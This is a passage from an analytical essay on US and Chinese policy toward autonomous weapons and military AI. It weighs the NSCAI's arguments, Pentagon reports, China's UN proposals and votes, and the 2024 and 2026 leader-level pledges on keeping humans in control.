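Robert Work thought that authoritarian leaders would automate because they distrust their officers. Kania starts from the same concern with control but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that Chinese leaders have long wanted to centralize command of the military and may be reluctant to give up control to individual people, "let alone machines", because they would fear losing the Party's "absolute command". On this reading, the PLA wants AI mainly to help commanders see more and decide faster, while authority stays at the top. Kania thought it "all but certain" that Xi himself would stay in the loop for nuclear weapons.

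Neither argument settles much. A machine cannot plot against the leadership, which supports Work's argument, but an enemy might hack or deceive it, as PLA authors fear, which supports Kania's. Her evidence is thin, though. She cites a 2018 article on the "political attributes" of military AI in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, but Wang and colleagues later found no PLA articles on making AI politically reliable. They suggest that PLA authors may have taken this for granted.

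The best evidence for Work's premise is the PLA's own phrase "five incapables," which refers to its officers' difficulties in judging a situation, understanding what their superiors intend, making operational decisions, deploying forces and handling surprises. Wang and colleagues think the PLA might use more advanced AI to make up for these weaknesses. However, the complaint is more about competence than loyalty, and software that advises weak officers would help as much as software that replaces them.

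Gao and Chen's proposal shows how Work and Kania could both be partly right. If headquarters controls the list of targets and software chooses which unit fires, senior commanders keep their power while junior officers lose some of theirs. Whether this delegates a lethal decision depends on how targets get onto the list. A person has approved each attack if a staff officer approves each entry, but not if sensors add entries automatically. The passage that Wang and colleagues translated does not specify how targets are added. Directive 3000.09 would not rule out either arrangement for an American commander.

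### The Pentagon's annual reports

The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the Chinese military would be an obvious place to publish any finding that China has a policy of delegating lethal decisions. The latest edition appears to be *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* reported that the department released it quietly just before Christmas 2025. Most of the Pentagon report's information on AI concerns 2024.

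Chapter 4, on spending and technology, says that Chinese companies were delivering AI to the PLA and advertising unmanned systems that supposedly used AI to navigate and coordinate. But these systems "generally still require human operators" to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. At the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024, companies displayed launchers for drone swarms and a model of a fighter that could direct accompanying drones. The chapter describes the AI features on show as either aspirations or "modest" abilities for narrow tasks.

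Much of the chapter's other material on AI covers China's shortage of advanced chips and its efforts to get around it, such as stockpiling chips or buying them through shell companies. The chapter contains no claim that China is willing to let machines make lethal decisions. Its finding that operators still set the targets is about what the technology could do, so it does not show that the PLA would insist on keeping those operators if the technology improved.

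In Chapter 5, which returns to AI as a special topic, the Department of War wrote that the PLA was still developing its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare, and listed "decision-making assistance" among the AI uses China was investing in. The passage closest to the officials' claim is about microchips. In it, the department described a PLA ambition for "tailored combat responses" through unmanned vehicles, alongside faster command decisions, but did not say whether a person would approve those responses.

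Earlier editions seem to have contained little that the officials could cite. The 2019 and 2020 editions were available when the NSCAI finished its report, yet the commission's endnotes on autonomous weapons cite neither. A Pentagon finding that China would delegate lethal decisions would have been a much better source than a news article about an advertisement. The passage on AI that DefenseScoop quoted from the 2024 edition mentioned AI that needs "less human input" to make deepfake images and video.

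The Pentagon may hold intelligence that it left out of these public reports. Still, if China was one of the unnamed competitors in President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon had described China's systems quite differently six months earlier.

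## The arms race argument and the prospect of an agreement with China

### The commission's case against a ban

Even if China will accept less human control over its weapons, that alone does not justify the United States rejecting a treaty or building faster. The NSCAI gave a further reason in its fourth judgment, where it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because it expected China and Russia to ignore the ban.

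The commission gave three reasons. Governments had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and the commission doubted that anyone could write a clear one that did not also restrict weapons the United States already had. It also thought nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors would need access to the weapons' code at short notice, and governments would probably refuse because revealing it would put the weapons' security at risk. Finally, the commission said commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mostly constrain countries that obey international law. If American allies joined without the United States, their forces would find it harder to fight alongside American ones.

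The definition problem is unrelated to Chinese intentions, and the verification problem is mostly unrelated to them. But a government worries about verification only to the extent that it suspects the other side of cheating, so distrust of China makes verification look like a bigger problem. The prediction that commitments would be empty depends entirely on a view of Chinese and Russian intentions.

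The only evidence the commission offered for that prediction was its earlier judgment that the two countries probably lacked rigorous procedures for these weapons. It did not cite any agreement that China had broken. How carefully a government tests its weapons may not indicate whether it would keep a treaty.

The definition problem has shrunk since 2021. On September 5, 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so neither Washington nor Beijing blocked it. The text does not settle the commission's worry about existing American weapons, but the commission can no longer be cited as evidence that governments have no shared definition.

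Although the commission rejected a ban, it said that limits on particular types of weapon might become acceptable once compliance could be verified. To help with verification, it proposed research on weapons that record their own operation. Inspectors could authenticate these records and spot-check them when they suspected a violation.

### Work's "moral imperative"

Robert Work gave a different reason for developing the weapons when the commission discussed its draft report in January 2021. He expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes in battle than people, and so to cause fewer casualties from misidentified targets. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he said (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*).

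Work's reasoning here doesn't depend on China. If autonomous weapons do spare civilians, that is a reason to want every army to have them, including the PLA. Work also calls this benefit a "hypothesis," a word he used in his 2015 speech about authoritarian regimes, so the duty he describes is to find out whether machines make fewer mistakes. A treaty could allow the research and testing this requires while still restricting use.

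### The critics and the replies to them

In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Michael Klare (2021) attributed the commission's rejection of a binding ban to its claim that Russia and China could not be trusted to behave ethically. He developed this criticism in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, comparing the commission's warnings with Cold War claims of a weapons "gap" and urging Congress to ask, before accepting an AI arms race, whether AI would really decide future battles.

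The comparison is partly justified. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. A forecast about an opponent had shaped American policy before anyone could check it. The commission's statement about empty commitments is also a forecast, which it qualified with "likely". Its conclusion that a ban would mainly burden law-abiding countries holds only if that forecast is right.

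A defender can answer that every defense policy rests on forecasts. Weapons take years to develop, and a government that waits for proof of its rival's intentions may not get it until a war. That is why Work advised planners to assume they are losing the race. This is a good argument for research and for building defenses against Chinese drones that need no operator. It is a weaker argument against negotiating, because the United States would give up little by talking and might learn more about China's intentions. Chinese planners could also follow Work's advice, and if both sides assume they are losing, both will speed up regardless of who is ahead.

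Mary Wareham, then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Dastin and Dave that the commission draft's focus on competing with Chinese and Russian investment "only serves to encourage arms races". A commission member from Microsoft warned of pressure to build machines that react quickly and could therefore escalate a conflict.

If American officials say that China will field drones that strike without approval, and the Pentagon builds similar ones to keep up, PLA planners will have a reason to remove the operator from their own drones, whatever they had intended before. If they do, the American claim will come true, and nobody will be able to tell whether it was right when officials first made it.

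The commission accepted this reasoning for nuclear weapons. It described nuclear command as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each protect themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The NSCAI wrote that a country would have less incentive to automate its launch decisions if it was confident that its rivals were not automating theirs. The commission did not extend the argument to conventional weapons, possibly because the temptation to cheat is greater there. Automating a nuclear launch offers little to a country whose missiles would survive a first strike, whereas a drone that keeps fighting through jamming is useful throughout a war.

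Defenders also argue that American restraint might not slow the PLA much, because the PLA has its own reasons to want AI, such as making up for officers it considers weak. They add that the commission took the risk of escalation seriously. Klare reported that arms control experts had urged the commission in November 2020 to support talks with Russia and China, and "tripwires" that would stop automated systems from escalating without human approval. The commission adopted these ideas in some form. It also suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent dangerous encounters between warships.

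These measures might prevent an accidental war, but they would not stop either side from building weapons in response to the other. According to *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to the commission in Just Security, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2015 for internationally agreed limits short of a total ban. These could be new rules, policy standards or best practices. The article argued that such limits could reduce the risk of escalation and build confidence that countries interpret the law the same way. The limits would still face the verification problem the commission raised.

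### What Chinese writers and diplomats say about the United States

If mutual fear is driving the two programs, Chinese military writers should describe American intentions much as American officials describe Chinese ones. There is some evidence that they do. The National University of Defense Technology researchers, for example, warned of intervention by a "hegemonic country," a phrase PLA writers commonly use for the United States. Elsa Kania's earlier report *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that the PLA's early thinking about AI owed a good deal to its study of American military programs, which then included Work's third offset.

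In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through the technology. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's arms control director, told a UN committee in October 2026 that the United States was "obsessed with absolute strategic advantages", and gave the Golden Dome missile defense system as one example, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). Seven months earlier, the Pentagon's Emil Michael had used the scenario of a Chinese missile attack to explain why Golden Dome had to be automated.

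Sun was talking about the nuclear balance, though, not AI, and diplomats have an interest in blaming the other side. None of these statements is an accusation that the United States wants machines to decide whom to kill. They are better evidence that each side fears the other's technology than that China makes exactly the same claim about the United States.

### What China proposes to ban

China has taken part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons since they began. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In April 2018 Chinese diplomats said they wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development.

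China's position paper of that month explained what it meant by such a weapon. It listed five basic characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns by itself, and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

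Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five characteristics. The radar-hunting drone on its third mission, with its link jammed, has at most three. It is lethal, it operates without human control after launch, and nobody can recall it. But it attacks only radars in its library, and it doesn't rewrite its own purposes. If China's ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics, it would not cover this drone. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would already be illegal under the law of war, so the ban would add little to existing law.

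China refined the idea in a 2022 working paper, which separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons had much the same five features. Acceptable weapons could have a high degree of autonomy as long as they stayed under human control and people could suspend them at any time. The jammed drone fits neither category, because it is too discriminating to be unacceptable but people cannot suspend it. China could close this gap by treating any weapon that people cannot stop as unacceptable. That limit would probably be stricter than Directive 3000.09, which does not require a working abort link in every case.

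The commission expected China to sign a ban and break it. But China could just as easily sign the ban it has proposed, comply with it and give up almost nothing, so the commission's phrase "empty ones" could be right for a reason the commission did not give.

### China's record on promises and votes

China's record on other agreements is mixed. It signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996 and has announced no test since, but it never ratified the treaty. American officials have accused it of small secret tests, which it denies. In 2015 Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye found a sharp fall in break-ins by Chinese groups the following year, though the fall had begun before the agreement. In late 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said publicly that China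 had gone well beyond the agreement's terms.

The hacking agreement is the closer parallel because outsiders have similar trouble checking what software a drone is running. It suggests that China might keep a promise on autonomous weapons for a while, then gradually stop. That is a good reason to want verification, but it is a narrower claim than the commission's.

In 2023, the United States voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons passed by a UN General Assembly committee, and China abstained, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). The following year, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed a similar resolution in the full assembly, the United Nations reported.

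By December 2025 the American position had changed. The assembly passed that year's resolution by 164 votes to 6, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States and Russia voted against it, and China was one of seven countries that abstained. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) urges the parties to the Geneva talks to finish drafting elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations", but does not ban anything.

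The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. China neither opposed it nor abstained. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation objected to the resolution as a step toward "a global governance regime" that would put AI under central control. This objection applies to international regulation of AI in general, so it would stand even if China could be trusted completely.

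China's abstentions don't show much about what the PLA would do. With Washington and Moscow opposed, Beijing can look reasonable without having to accept a limit. Still, the votes fit poorly with the view that Chinese bad faith is the main obstacle to a treaty.

The Geneva talks continued in November 2026 at a conference to review the convention. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 countries to move toward a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The delegates agreed only to more talks. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and reported that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be binding.

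### Human control of nuclear weapons

The NSCAI had more specific evidence of Chinese reluctance on nuclear weapons. In unofficial talks, Chinese participants had hesitated over a promise that only humans would authorize a launch. If Russia and China refused to make that promise, the commission wanted Washington to lead an international campaign condemning them.

China made a version of the promise on November 16, 2024, when Xi and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Either the hesitation that the commission reported was not a settled refusal, or Chinese leaders changed their minds within four years.

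The affirmation is a single sentence with no inspections attached, and it does not cover AI that might warn a leader of an incoming attack, so a skeptic could call it the kind of empty commitment the commission predicted. But the commission had recommended seeking this pledge, while acknowledging that nobody could verify it, because it thought even an unverifiable promise might make both sides less nervous. It is hard to hold that view and also dismiss every unverifiable Chinese promise about conventional weapons as worthless.

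A year later, the General Assembly demanded continued human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations reported that nine countries voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France but not China. The United States, Britain and France had already jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so their votes do not show that they wanted machines to launch missiles. A country's position on a UN resolution is therefore not a reliable guide to its practice, and this applies equally to China.

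### The Trump-Xi talks of November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The main account of what they agreed comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke on CNBC on November 20 after returning from the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted him. Bessent used the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", or SI.

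He described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that, under the agreement, people would always have to be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He immediately added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

A rule that humans must be involved in any military decision might cover each strike by the radar drone, while a rule that they must be involved only in launching a major operation would let one general approve an invasion and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. "Involved" is also at least as loose as "appropriate levels of human judgment", because it describes the person who chose the valley, the hours and the types of radar, even on the mission that nobody could stop.

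China gave a broader account, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China had used similar language in its 2022 working paper for weapons it considered acceptable despite a high degree of autonomy. A Chinese official could therefore endorse the phrase without promising that a person would approve each attack. Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

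*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, both governments published the wording of the 2024 nuclear affirmation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work.

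Bessent nevertheless presented it as one of the trip's major achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it. In June, the administration had accused unnamed competitors of using autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. If China was one of them, the administration was now treating Xi's word on the subject as valuable. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December, neither government appears to have published a text of what they agreed in Shenzhen.
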